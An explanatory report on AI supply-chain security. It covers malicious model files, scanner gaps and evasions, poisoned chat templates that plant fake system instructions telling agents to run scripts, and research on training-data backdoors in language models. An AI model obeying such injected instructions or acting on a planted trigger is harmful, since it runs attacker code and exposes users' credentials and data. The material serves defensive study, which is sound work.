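# Security gaps in AI supply chains, attack prevention and incident reporting

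## How AI systems are assembled and what ordinary security practice assumes

The supply chain of an AI system is everything that goes into the system before it answers a query: the training data, the model, the software that trains, stores and runs the model, and the organisations and volunteers behind each of these. Most companies that use AI start from a pre-trained model, one that somebody else has trained, and add public code and their own data. AI security, the protection of such a system from attackers, therefore depends on many people the company has never met.

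Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) measured the software part of this in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*. They assembled a reference stack of 48 open-source projects, all with documented production use, covering every job from collecting data to serving answers. They then traced the projects' dependencies, the packages that a program needs in order to run. The 48 projects name 4,664 packages directly. Including the packages that those need in turn, the count reaches 11,508, and the whole stack comes to about 392 million lines of code. Dependencies add nearly four lines of code for every line in the 48 projects. A small deployment needs far less software, so these totals describe the wider ecosystem rather than a typical system.

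### One chatbot, from training data to tools

Suppose an insurance company wants a website chatbot that can answer policyholders' questions and look up claims. The chatbot is built around a large language model, whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers learned in training.

*A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) divides the life of such a system into 32 stages. A new stage starts whenever there is a change in who has access, which files they can reach or how they can reach them. The people who could tamper with the system include outsiders with no legitimate access, insiders such as data labellers, intermediaries who run hubs or maintain libraries, and end users. The scheme is based on earlier literature and shows where tampering could happen, but not how often it does. The insurer's chatbot needs only eight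 of these stages, some of them merged.

The developer of the base model assembles the training data by gathering text from the open web, paying annotators to label or rank examples, and generating some text with other models. Anyone who can publish a page that the developer's crawler will visit can tamper with this data, as can an annotator who mislabels examples on purpose. Cesarano and Monperrus cite work by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who put the cost of poisoning a web-scale dataset at $60.

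Training the base model takes so much computing power that few organisations do it. The insurer picks one of their models. During training, an employee of the developer or an intruder in its computing cluster could plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger.

Next the insurer, or a contractor, fine-tunes the model by training it further on a smaller dataset, here some thousands of past customer conversations. This either changes all the weights or produces a small extra file, called an adapter, that works properly only with the exact base model it was trained on. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) lists backdoors inherited from the base model, poisoned instruction data and attacks through the interfaces of fine-tuning services. Who could poison the data depends on the kind of training. Batzolis and colleagues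 point out that the people who write example answers can slip in bad ones, while the people who rank answers, to steer the model toward human preferences and safety limits, can corrupt the rankings. A company that checks only the example answers could therefore miss corrupted rankings.

If the model is now too large for the insurer's machines, an engineer compresses it, usually by quantization, which stores each weight less precisely, for instance as an 8-bit integer instead of a 32-bit number. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) treats this conversion as a separate point of attack, because researchers have built models in which the rounding triggers the bad behaviour. Such a model can pass every test at full precision. The insurer might instead download a copy that a stranger has already compressed, and Cesarano and Monperrus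 note that such derivatives often keep the original's name.

That copy, like the base model, would probably come from a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face where people publish and download models and datasets. The uploader supplies the file, and the hub's operator stores and serves it. Either of them could alter the file, and so could anyone who breaks into their accounts. Batzolis and colleagues add that when a publisher retires a model, an attacker may be able to register the abandoned name and publish something else under it.

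To run the downloaded model, the engineers need a loading library such as PyTorch and the packages it depends on. Smith and Ingram describe a late 2022 attack that used one of these packages and required no change to a model or to PyTorch's own code. The nightly test version of PyTorch used a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept in its own package index. The attacker uploaded a different package with the same name to PyPI, the main public index for Python software. Python's standard installer gave PyPI priority, so it fetched the attacker's version, which collected usernames, IP addresses, environment variables and files from users' home directories and sent them out.

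To deploy the model, the insurer runs it on an inference server, the program that receives questions and returns answers. The server often sits behind a gateway that routes requests to several models. Open-source projects and cloud companies supply both. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) observes that the dangers at this step are mundane. A server without authentication lets a stranger use up expensive processor time or copy the model, and a compromised gateway library exposes every request to malicious code. Early in 2026 attackers compromised one such library, LiteLLM. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, they entered through a dependency in the project's build-and-release pipeline and published a backdoored version that stole cloud credentials and other keys.

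The tools come last. Once the chatbot can search policy documents, open a claim file and send an email, it is an AI agent, a system in which a model uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) notes that plugins, search indexes and prompt templates may each come from a different provider with its own update schedule. Some agents automatically install community-written skills, and *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) warns that one malicious entry in a shared registry can reach all of these agents. End users, such as a policyholder with an ordinary login, also enter at this stage and can type anything into the chatbot. If the insurer or its supplier later trains on those conversations, the text re-enters the supply chain at the first step.

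The insurer is responsible for the finished chatbot, but Batzolis and colleagues note that a company in its position can usually see little of the decisions made upstream.

### Harm, weakness, attack, incident

Security specialists sort harm under three headings, with standard definitions in *CIA Triad*, a glossary entry from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see information. The chatbot loses it when one policyholder reads another's claim, or when a competitor copies the model. Integrity means that nobody improperly alters or destroys information. An attacker violates it by changing the weights so that the chatbot misstates what a policy covers. Availability means timely and reliable access, which a flood of junk requests can take away. The headings overlap. In *Position*, Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2024) class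 the poisoning of training data as a breach of integrity, and also of availability if the model becomes too poor to use.

MITRE, an American non-profit, keeps the main public catalogue of weaknesses. Its *About CWE* defines a weakness as a condition that could, in some circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability. The chatbot has a weakness because it receives its operator's instructions and the text of customers' documents in the same input, and may follow instructions in either.

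A vulnerability is a weakness in an actual system that an attacker could exploit. The general weakness is exploitable in the insurer's chatbot because the chatbot reads attachments from anybody and has permission to open every claim. OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* explains that a type of flaw gets a CWE number, while a publicly known flaw in one product gets a number on the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) list. CVE-2023-29374, for example, is a flaw in LangChain, a framework for connecting language models to data and tools. An attacker could make one of LangChain's components run arbitrary code through a Python command that executes text as a program.

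An attack occurs when someone carries out the threat. For example, a fraudster sends the insurer an attachment with hidden instructions for the chatbot to email recent claims to an outside address. Placing text in a model's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions is called prompt injection.

If the chatbot sends the claims, the insurer has a security incident, but if a mail filter stops the message, whether it counts as one depends on the definition. NIST, the US standards agency, defines a security incident as any occurrence that "actually or potentially jeopardizes" confidentiality, integrity or availability, which includes the blocked email. The European Union's NIS2 Directive uses "incident" only for events that caused an actual compromise. It calls an event that could have caused one, but was prevented or did not materialise, a "near miss", so two accurate counts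 of attacks on the same chatbot can differ.

Bieringer and colleagues define an AI security incident broadly, as any event that involves an AI system and results from an attack. They also include what testers find when they attack a system with permission. The definition excludes errors with no attacker involved, such as a chatbot misquoting an insurance excess, even if they cost a customer money. Specialists dispute whether the two kinds of event belong in one reporting scheme.

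### Attacks on AI and attacks that use AI

A criminal who uses a language model to write convincing emails to the insurer's staff is using AI against an ordinary target. Bieringer and colleagues call this offensive AI usage and distinguish it from AI security. The distinction makes practical sense because the staff need the same defences against a fraudulent email whether a person or a model wrote it, and because this criminal, unlike the fraudster with the attachment, has not interfered with an AI system.

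Some attacks both target an AI system and use it to attack someone else. Smith and Ingram describe chat applications that post a model's output back to the website without making it safe first. On the insurer's site, a customer could word a question so that the chatbot includes a script in its answer. The site would save the conversation, and when a claims handler opened it later, the browser would run the script with the handler's access to company records. The customer would be using the chatbot to write the code that attacks the handler, but this also counts as an attack on AI because it works only if the customer manipulates the model. The flaw in the web page is cross-site scripting (CWE-79), which is familiar and has a well-known remedy.

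### The ordinary routine and what it takes for granted

Security teams have a settled routine for ordinary software. They list the components of each system, sometimes as a machine-readable bill of materials. They verify digital signatures, which show that a file came from the holder of a certain key and that nobody has changed it since. Scanners compare the installed versions with the CVE list and search files for known malicious code. When a supplier publishes a fix, the team installs it. If monitoring software finds signs of intrusion, the team isolates the affected machines, shuts the intruder out and restores from backups. It then reports the incident to the supplier, to the authorities or to other companies. In Europe, NIS2 requires the organisations it covers to do much of this, including incident handling, backups, supply chain security and vulnerability handling.

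This routine can fail even for ordinary software. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a compromised build system can put a valid signature on malicious code, as happened with LiteLLM. The routine still works well enough to be standard because four things are mostly true of ordinary software: a team can tell data from code, a flaw has a location and a fix, someone can reproduce a failure, and someone is responsible for fixing the flaw. Later sections test these assumptions against AI systems.

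Telling data from code lets a security team focus on code, which is more dangerous. The team restricts which programs may run and applies lighter checks to photographs and spreadsheets of figures. However, data can sometimes be executed as code. In SQL injection, another catalogued weakness, a website passes a visitor's text to its database in a way that makes the database execute part of it as a command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the text separately from the command, so that the database treats it only as data.

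Patching a flaw requires a specific place to fix. Bieringer and colleagues describe most ordinary vulnerabilities as clearly defined bugs that an engineer can trace to part of a program or to a library it imports, though they grant that some are broader and that a fix may cover them only partly. Responsible disclosure also assumes that the supplier can repair the flaw. Whoever finds it tells the supplier privately and waits an agreed time before publishing, so that the supplier can fix it first.

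A supplier also wants to reproduce the failure, first to confirm the report and later to check that the patch worked. This is fairly easy with ordinary software. Cesarano and Monperrus observe that it fails visibly, with an error message that points to the spot, and that lockfiles, which record the exact version of every dependency, let a team rebuild the system as it was. Reproducible builds let even outsiders check a supplier's work. Anyone who compiles the same source code in the same environment should get a bit-for-bit identical file, and a mismatch reveals tampering.

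A vulnerability report has to reach an owner who can write the patch and warn the users, and that owner may not be willing to act. Bieringer and colleagues cite research in which organisations tended to assume that security was some other team's job. With the LangChain flaw, it was at least clear who owned the code.

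## Model files that run code when they are loaded

The model that the insurer's engineer downloads for the chatbot is mostly a long list of numbers, so the usual security routine treats the file as data. In several common formats, though, the file also contains instructions that the engineer's computer runs while opening it. Before the model is used, whoever wrote those instructions already has the same access as the engineer.

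### How pickle rebuilds a model

A Python program holds a model in memory as objects, such as arrays of weights, layers and settings. Saving the model turns these objects into a stream of bytes (serialization), and loading it turns the bytes back into objects (deserialization). Python's built-in tool for both is pickle. PyTorch adopted it as its official format in 2018, and pickle still dominates in practice, according to *The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025).

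Pickle has to handle any object a programmer might define, so a pickle file is a short program for rebuilding the object. If the object is an array of weights, an instruction near the start of the file names a function that builds arrays, and Python imports that function. The next few instructions supply its arguments, which specify where the numbers are, what type they have and how many rows and columns they form. An instruction called REDUCE then makes Python call the function with those arguments, and the result is the array. Python works through the file this way until it has rebuilt the whole model.

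Loading a pickle file can call any function that Python can import, including one that runs operating system commands. An attacker can add such a call to a genuine model without changing the rest, and the model will still load and work as expected. Pickle is designed to call functions by name, so there is no bug to patch, and Python's documentation warns against opening pickles from untrusted sources.

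*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a simple attack from March 2026, in which a repository posed as a Qwen2 language model but had no weights, only a 10.2-kilobyte pickle. Opening the file started a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's computer to the attacker's through which the attacker can type commands. The file stayed up for three days and was downloaded 108 times. When it was discovered, every scanner on Hugging Face had either reported no issue or not yet finished.

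Since version 2.6, PyTorch has by default read pickles in a restricted mode called "weights only". This mode accepts arrays of numbers and a few basic types and refuses to import anything else. It blocks the attack just described, but it also blocks many harmless files that contain more than numbers, and users who need those files can turn the restriction off.

### What safetensors leaves out

Hugging Face developed the safetensors format to prevent model files from running code when they are loaded. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains that a safetensors file holds only numerical data, so it has no place for a function call. This solves the problem for the weights themselves.

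A model's weights can be used only with code that determines how many layers the model has and how to compute with the numbers in each. For well-known families of models, the loading library already contains that code, and a small configuration file in the repository only has to specify the family and the dimensions. For a new design, the publisher adds Python files to the repository and a line in the configuration file that points to them. Hugging Face's libraries are supposed to run these files only if the user sets an option called trust_remote_code to "True". An engineer who does so, perhaps because the model will not load otherwise, runs a stranger's code even if the weights are stored in a safe format.

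JFrog, a software security company, found an attack of this kind on 24 November 2026. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's report. A new account published a fake Llama model whose configuration file pointed to the attacker's Python code. The code gathered passwords and access keys from the machine and uploaded them to the attacker's own repository on Hugging Face, which a company using the hub would have little reason to block. Two pickle files contained the same code. Five hours later the account published another model, which had no weights or pickle files, and the hub gave no warning about it.

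JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built and uploaded the models. Fourteen seconds after uploading the first one, the agent tested it on its own machine, and the test published its operator's keys. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

Leaving trust_remote_code off would have stopped the attacker's Python files from running. But this protects users only if the library checks the same files that it later runs. In 2026, researchers at Zafran Labs found three ways around the option in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. According to The Hacker News, a security news site, people downloaded the library more than 8.1 million times in July 2026.

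Diffusers fetched a model in two steps. It first requested the configuration and stopped if it found custom code that the user had not agreed to run. It then separately requested the rest of the repository and loaded it without checking again, so any code that appeared only in the second step would run. In one of the flaws (CVE-2026-45804), an attacker could change the configuration between the two requests. In another (CVE-2026-44827), the attacker named the custom code file "None.py", after Python's word for an empty value, and the check missed it. The third (CVE-2026-44513) also let code from a hub repository run with the option off.

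Programmers call this type of flaw "time of check to time of use", and it is common in ordinary software too. The solution is to download one fixed copy, then check and load that same copy. Diffusers version 0.38.0 corrected all three flaws in early May 2026, so private disclosure and patching worked in this case.

Datasets can also carry code. Zhao and colleagues describe how, in 2024, a dataset in an unusual format could include its own loading script, which Hugging Face's standard loading function ran by default. Such scripts were still a danger two years later, when intruders broke into Hugging Face through a malicious dataset, as reported in SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*.

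### Chat templates

People who run language models on their own computers mostly use the GGUF format. In January 2026, Pillar Security, which sells AI security products, counted more than 180,000 quantized models on Hugging Face, about 88% of them in GGUF. A GGUF file holds the model's weights and metadata, which can include a chat template.

A chat model reads one continuous text, with markers that separate the operator's instructions from the user's message. The template is a small program that assembles this text every time the user sends a message. It is written in Jinja2, a language that can give templates access to Python's functions. JFrog explains that software that runs a template without a sandbox to block this access will therefore run any code an attacker has put in the template. The makers of llama-cpp-python, a popular program for running GGUF models, fixed this vulnerability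 in version 0.2.72. Zhao and colleagues had rated GGUF secure "as of current knowledge" in 2024.

A sandbox does not help against a template that only changes the text given to the model. The template controls everything the model reads, so its author can insert instructions that neither the operator nor the user typed. Pillar Security points out that anyone who reads a template can spot the extra lines. Few people read them, because they do not think of templates as code that needs review.

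In November 2026 a researcher publishing as malspark found two sets of attackers who used this method (ThreatRoundup, *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the*, 2026). The researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, read 572,184 chat templates without running them, and found five malicious repositories from two accounts. All five advertised "uncensored" models.

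Two of the models had a Windows program attached after the weights, in a part of the file that the software that runs models never reads. At first their templates were harmless. On 26 November the account replaced them with versions that made the model begin every reply with a line of code for PowerShell, the Windows command tool. A user who pasted the line into PowerShell would extract the hidden program and start it. The program could steal saved browser passwords, record keystrokes, target cryptocurrency wallets and mine cryptocurrency when the computer was idle.

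The other three models targeted AI agents with access to a command line. When a user's message contained the words "What is", the template added a fake system instruction for the agent to download and run a script. Malspark could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

Loading these five files ran no malicious code. The attack needed a person or an agent to act on the model's text, and neither antivirus software nor pickle scanners flagged the files. Changing the format would not have helped much. *免費本地AI藏致命木馬｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保*, by the Hong Kong journalist 黃, quotes a warning from Spectrum Security that safetensors models also rely on templates, which are stored in a separate file. An engineer who carefully read the template before 26 November would have approved it and then received the malicious one with the next update.

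### Loaders with a "safe" setting

Some developers have tried to keep the convenience of pickle, which stores the whole model in one file, without the danger. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) examines two of these attempts: the "safe mode" of Keras, a widely used library for building neural networks, and Skops, a tool for saving and sharing models made with the scikit-learn library. Both describe the model in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data that cannot itself contain a running program. The researchers read the source code and found six previously unknown flaws, each of which let a model file run any code its author chose.

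A Keras model's JSON description lists its layers, and Keras looks up each one by name. The researchers found that they could give the name of an ordinary Python function where Keras expected a layer, and Keras would import the function and call it, as pickle does. The Keras developers then restricted the names to trusted modules, mostly Keras's own. The researchers got around this restriction by using Keras's own functions, one of which turned safe mode off. They also found that Keras silently ignored a request for safe mode when the file was in an older Keras format.

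Skops asks the user to approve any unfamiliar component before it loads a model. Two flaws made Skops show the user one part of the description for approval and act on another, much as Diffusers checked one download and loaded the next. The third made Skops switch without warning to a pickle-based loader if the file was not the expected kind of archive.

The developers fixed all six flaws. But Google's security team, which handled the Keras reports, told the researchers that a truly safe mode was not really possible in Python, and that "Loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code". That is too pessimistic for formats such as ONNX, which permits only a limited set of predefined mathematical operations. This limits what an attacker can do, but ONNX cannot represent some models. Digregorio and colleagues conclude that the more a format can express, the more dangerous it is, regardless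 of its notation.

They also surveyed practitioners, 53 of whom had shared or loaded models. On a scale from 1 to 10, these people rated their comfort with loading a stranger's Keras model at an average of 4.5 with safe mode off and 7.8 with it on. The number who worried about malicious code fell from 44 to 8. The sample is small and the researchers recruited it partly through social media, but the word "safe" clearly reassured people about a setting that has at least three security holes.

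### How scanners work and what they miss

Because people will keep sharing files that can run code, hubs and companies scan them. The simplest scanners read the instructions in a pickle file without running them and check the function names against a list.

A complete list of forbidden functions is hard to write. Only a few Python functions are dangerous in themselves, but many harmless-looking ones, in Python and the libraries used with it, call them internally. A list of permitted functions avoids this problem, but every machine learning library needs different functions and keeps adding new ones, so the scanner flags harmless models. Picklescan, the tool that Hugging Face uses, combines both lists and leaves the user to judge any function on neither. Liu and colleagues remark that users seldom know enough to do so.

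Liu and colleagues set out to measure how much such scanners miss, and USENIX Security, a leading academic conference, published their paper in 2026. They traced every route by which five major libraries end up opening a pickle, including routes that pass through archives and compressed files. Then they searched Python and its libraries for functions that wrap a dangerous operation, used a language model to write a working attack for each, and ran the attacks to confirm them. The 2025 preprint reports these results against four leading scanners:

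- Of 22 loading routes, all the scanners missed 19.
- Of 133 usable functions, nearly all got past the scanners in general, and 89% got past even the best one.
- Of 9 ways to make a scanner stop with an error, 7 worked on all of them.

Expert researchers built these attacks with access to the scanners and reported them to the developers, so the figures describe what a determined attacker could have done in 2025, not what attackers usually do. However, at least one of the tricks has been found outside the laboratory. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models on Hugging Face in deliberately damaged pickle files. Python follows a pickle's instructions in order, so the malicious code ran before Python reached the damage, but Picklescan reported an error and did not flag the code. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) reports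 that the models had apparently been online for more than eight months.

Better static analysis, meaning analysis that does not run the file, examines what the code would do with its data. MalHug, a system Zhao and colleagues built in 2024, extracts the code from pickles, some Keras files and dataset loading scripts. It then traces where data flows, for instance from a file of saved passwords to a network connection, and compares the result with known attack patterns. The Chinese financial company Ant Group ran MalHug for over three months on its own copy of Hugging Face, which had more than 705,000 models and 176,000 datasets. It found 91 malicious models and 9 malicious dataset scripts, some of which stole browser passwords or opened reverse shells.

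Static analysis works only if the tool has been built to read the file's format. Several weeks after the flaws in Keras and Skops became public, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded their attacks on both to the Hugging Face hub, with the company's permission. None of the hub's four scanners could read Skops files, and the hub labelled two of the three Skops attacks "Safe". It also labelled a harmless Keras model "Unsafe" because the model contained a type of layer that can hold code.

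Machine learning can replace rules written by hand. *SafePickle*, a paper from February 2026, describes a classifier trained on harmless and malicious pickles, and reports that it detected all nine files that Liu and colleagues had designed to evade scanners. On a separate collection from other researchers, the classifier reached an F1 score of about 81%, which combines how many malicious files a tool detects with how many of its alarms are correct. That is a good research result, but the classifier would still make far too many errors for a hub with millions of models.

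The remaining approach is to run the file in isolation and watch what it does. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) builds on the observation that a program loading a model mostly reads the model file and reserves memory, while text editors and games do a much wider range of things. The researchers loaded 600 harmless models that they had generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face, and recorded every request to the operating system. They checked the unfamiliar requests by hand and arrived at a list of 27 kinds of permitted action. Their tool, RE-MOAT, flags a model that does anything else, such as starting another program or connecting to a server.

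RE-MOAT detected all 31 demonstration attacks that the researchers tried, including four based on a flaw that was not yet public. They also compared it with other tools on 334 pickle models, 59 of which they counted as malicious.

| Tool | Method | Harmless models flagged or blocked (of 275) | Malicious models missed (of 59) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Static rules for dangerous operations | 35 (12.7%) | 5 (8.5%) |
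| Fickling | List of permitted imports | 117 (42.5%) | 0 |
| PyTorch "weights only" | Short list of permitted types | 117 (42.5%) | 0 |
| ModelTracer | Runs the file and looks for a few suspicious actions | 1 (0.4%) | 17 (28.8%) |
| RE-MOAT | Runs the file and flags any unexpected action | 0 | 0 |

RE-MOAT's perfect score depends partly on how the models were labeled. Earlier researchers had classed 21 more of these models as malicious, and RE-MOAT flagged none of them, so by the earlier labels it missed 26% of the malicious models. Eighteen of the 21 only print a message on the screen, which shows that the file can run code but does no harm. A tool that looks for damage can reasonably leave them out, though a hub operator might still want to know about them. Any count of malicious models depends on what is classed as malicious, including MalHug's 91, since some of the models in this collection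 came from the repositories that MalHug's developers had used.

In the largest test, the researchers collected 88,789 PyTorch and Keras files from Hugging Face repositories last updated in 2025 and managed to run 77,974 of them. RE-MOAT flagged 23 files, and the researchers inspected them and found that all 23 were malicious. Nobody inspected the other 77,951, so the number of malicious files that RE-MOAT missed is unknown. The test covered only loading, so it would have missed code designed to wait until the model answers a question. Malware can also detect monitoring and avoid doing anything malicious while it is monitored. The researchers have no defence against that, though they know of no model file that does it. RE-MOAT would probably also have missed malspark's five models, because a model that writes a dangerous command does nothing unusual to the computer that runs it.

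### Five malicious repositories in 3.27 million

Even a very accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms when almost everything it examines is harmless. A scanner that caught all five of the repositories malspark found and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the others would have a far lower error rate than most of those in the table. Across 3.27 million repositories, it would still raise about 3,270 false alarms, and only about one alarm in 655 would be real. An analyst who spent ten minutes on each alarm would need about 545 hours to check them all. For half of the alarms to be real, the scanner could wrongly flag no more than about one in 650,000 repositories.

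This is mainly a problem for the hub. The insurer, which might download 50 models a year, would expect a false alarm from the same scanner once every 20 years. It would also be unlikely ever to download one of the five malicious repositories by chance.

RE-MOAT comes closer to what a hub needs. It raised no false alarms on some 78,000 harmless files, so its true false-alarm rate is probably below 0.004%. That could still mean up to about 125 false alarms across 3.27 million repositories. By contrast, Protect AI's scanner, one of the commercial scanners Hugging Face uses, had reported 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models by April 2025, according to Hugging Face figures cited by Digregorio and colleagues. Many of those are presumably harmless models with a feature that an attacker could abuse, and users who see that many warnings will learn to ignore them.

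There is decent evidence that malicious files are rare, which is one argument for treating the threat as minor. The other is that hubs remove such files quickly. Malspark found five, or one repository in about 650,000, MalHug found 91, or one model in about 7,700, and RE-MOAT found 23, or one file in about 3,400. These rates differ so much because the tools looked for different things in different places. Malspark searched for poisoned GGUF files, so its result is little evidence about pickles, and because its scan covered a single day, it could not include files the hub had already taken down. Each figure is a minimum for the kind of attack that the tool could recognise.

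The evidence on how quickly Hugging Face removes malicious models is mixed. It disabled the repositories in the JFrog case within hours, and all five of malspark's were gone by 29 November, three days after the attacker activated the PowerShell trick. The two models that ReversingLabs found stayed up for more than eight months, although they may have been somebody's experiment, since they were not disguised as a popular model. Researchers were also able to download the 23 files that RE-MOAT flagged, despite the hub's scanners.

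Fast removal helps less when a malicious repository can reach many users within a day. In May 2026, a repository imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter, copying its description almost word for word. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the repository included a script that fetched password-stealing software. It topped Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, according to The Hacker News (2026), which adds that the attackers had probably inflated the number to win trust. Some attackers now plan for removal. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* describes a campaign from late November 2026 that used 3,501 Hugging Face pages, all created on one day. JFrog, which uncovered the campaign, thinks the attackers expected each batch to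 last a couple of days and had the next one ready.

Download counts are a poor measure of harm in any of these cases. Malspark's models had 2,807 downloads when they were removed, and the title of malspark's own report gives a figure of more than 2,400 "victims". But some of those downloads came before the PowerShell trick was active, and afterwards a user still had to paste the command. Nobody has published a count of infected computers. Removing a model also doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded, and some people keep using a model after a warning.

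So the reply is reasonably convincing for a company that downloads a few models from well-known publishers, but less so for a hub or for anyone who tries out whatever is trending. The precautions take little effort in either case. The insurer's engineer can prefer safetensors, leave trust_remote_code off, read the chat template and keep to one fixed version of the model. The engineer can also open new models on a machine that has no passwords, keys or internet connection, which limits the damage from malicious loading code even if every scanner missed it.

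## Behaviour hidden in a model's weights

Suppose the insurer's engineer takes all these precautions and downloads a safetensors file with a harmless chat template, and file scanners find nothing. The chatbot can still harm the company, because the numbers in the file determine what it writes. The attackers whom malspark found put their rule about the words "What is" in a readable template, but an attacker could train the same rule into the weights instead. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a person can infer what a script or a template does by inspecting it, but not what a trained model does.

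### A model with a condition

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a paper from Microsoft, define a backdoor as a conditional policy. Write p(y | x) for the probability that the model answers input x with output y, and call the trigger t. Then:

- if x contains t, p(y | x) = p_attacker(y | x), the behaviour that the attacker chose;
- otherwise, p(y | x) = p_clean(y | x), the behaviour of a normal model.

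Real backdoors can fail to activate when the trigger is present or activate when it is absent, so researchers report two figures. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the attacker's output, and the false trigger rate is the share of ordinary inputs that produce it. An attacker wants the attack success rate near 100% and the false trigger rate near zero.

A backdoor's trigger can be something other than a particular word. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, treats the trigger as any yes-or-no test of the input, such as whether it has a certain sentence structure or writing style. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to the length of the input, so every individual word can be harmless.

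One way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data with examples that pair the trigger with the behaviour the attacker wants. The model then learns the backdoor during the developer's own training, so the attacker needs no access to the model. An attacker who has the model file, such as an intruder in a publisher's hub account, can instead edit the weights directly, without any training data.

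The third way is to alter the architecture, the sequence of calculations that uses the weights. An attacker could add a branch that checks the input for a pattern and overrides the normal result. Further training changes the weights but may leave this branch intact. But a reviewer could find the branch by reading the model's code, which is impossible with the other two methods. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) treats weight manipulation and architecture backdoors as separate categories. It covers a multi-year programme on backdoors by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community.

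### A quadrillion possible triggers

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 100,000³, or 10¹⁵, three-token triggers. Trying them all at a thousand per second would take about 32,000 years, and each extra token would multiply that time by 100,000. The tester would also have to recognise the attacker's output when it appeared.

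Ordinary quality tests don't help find backdoors either. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), backdoored models averaged 58.5% on a set of standard benchmarks, and an unpoisoned model of the same size scored 58.3%. The trading firm Jane Street set a public puzzle to find backdoors in three models, each with 671 billion parameters (learned numbers). One participant, zxsimon, recalls in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* that using an automated assistant to send the models a wide variety of prompts did not work.

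The figure of 10¹⁵ exaggerates the difficulty, though, because many backdoors also respond to inexact triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models to respond to a five-token trigger and then tested parts of it. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time, but other models needed more. *TokenScanner* (2026) uses the same weakness to check adapters for image-generating models. It scores every token in the vocabulary, which is manageable, and finds fragments of the trigger or words close to it in meaning or form.

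### 250 documents

In October 2025 a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that when an attacker poisons a model's training data, the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their percentage of the data. Earlier researchers assumed that the attacker had to control a certain percentage, such as 0.1%. For a large model, which trains on hundreds of billions of tokens, that would mean poisoning hundreds of millions of them.

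In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document began with a passage of up to 1,000 characters from a real text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens. They wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

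The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an existing model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The insurer's contractor, who could slip bad examples into the fine-tuning data, would therefore not need many more if the dataset grew.

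The result is solid, but gibberish is about the mildest behaviour an attacker could plant. It would annoy policyholders without exposing their claims. The researchers also measured the gibberish backdoor right after initial training, and did not test whether it would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

A year later, Hu and colleagues tested whether a much more dangerous behaviour would survive later training on clean data. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn them into command-line agents. The trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on a computer at that company. When the agent encountered such a path, it was supposed to download and run a script from the attacker's website. The attacker could change that script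 at any time without modifying the model again.

The largest model issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts. This could reflect a success rate of only about 8% per attempt, but a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times. On comparable tasks without a trigger, the poisoned models issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts. The backdoor was stronger in larger models, rising from 13.1% at 600 million parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion.

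The form of the poisoned documents mattered greatly. Imitation chat transcripts in which an assistant obeyed the trigger achieved only 3.2% in the largest model. The 92.7% result came from ordinary-looking prose, such as notes on a software change, that stated the rule as a fact. A filter that looks for suspicious conversations would miss these documents.

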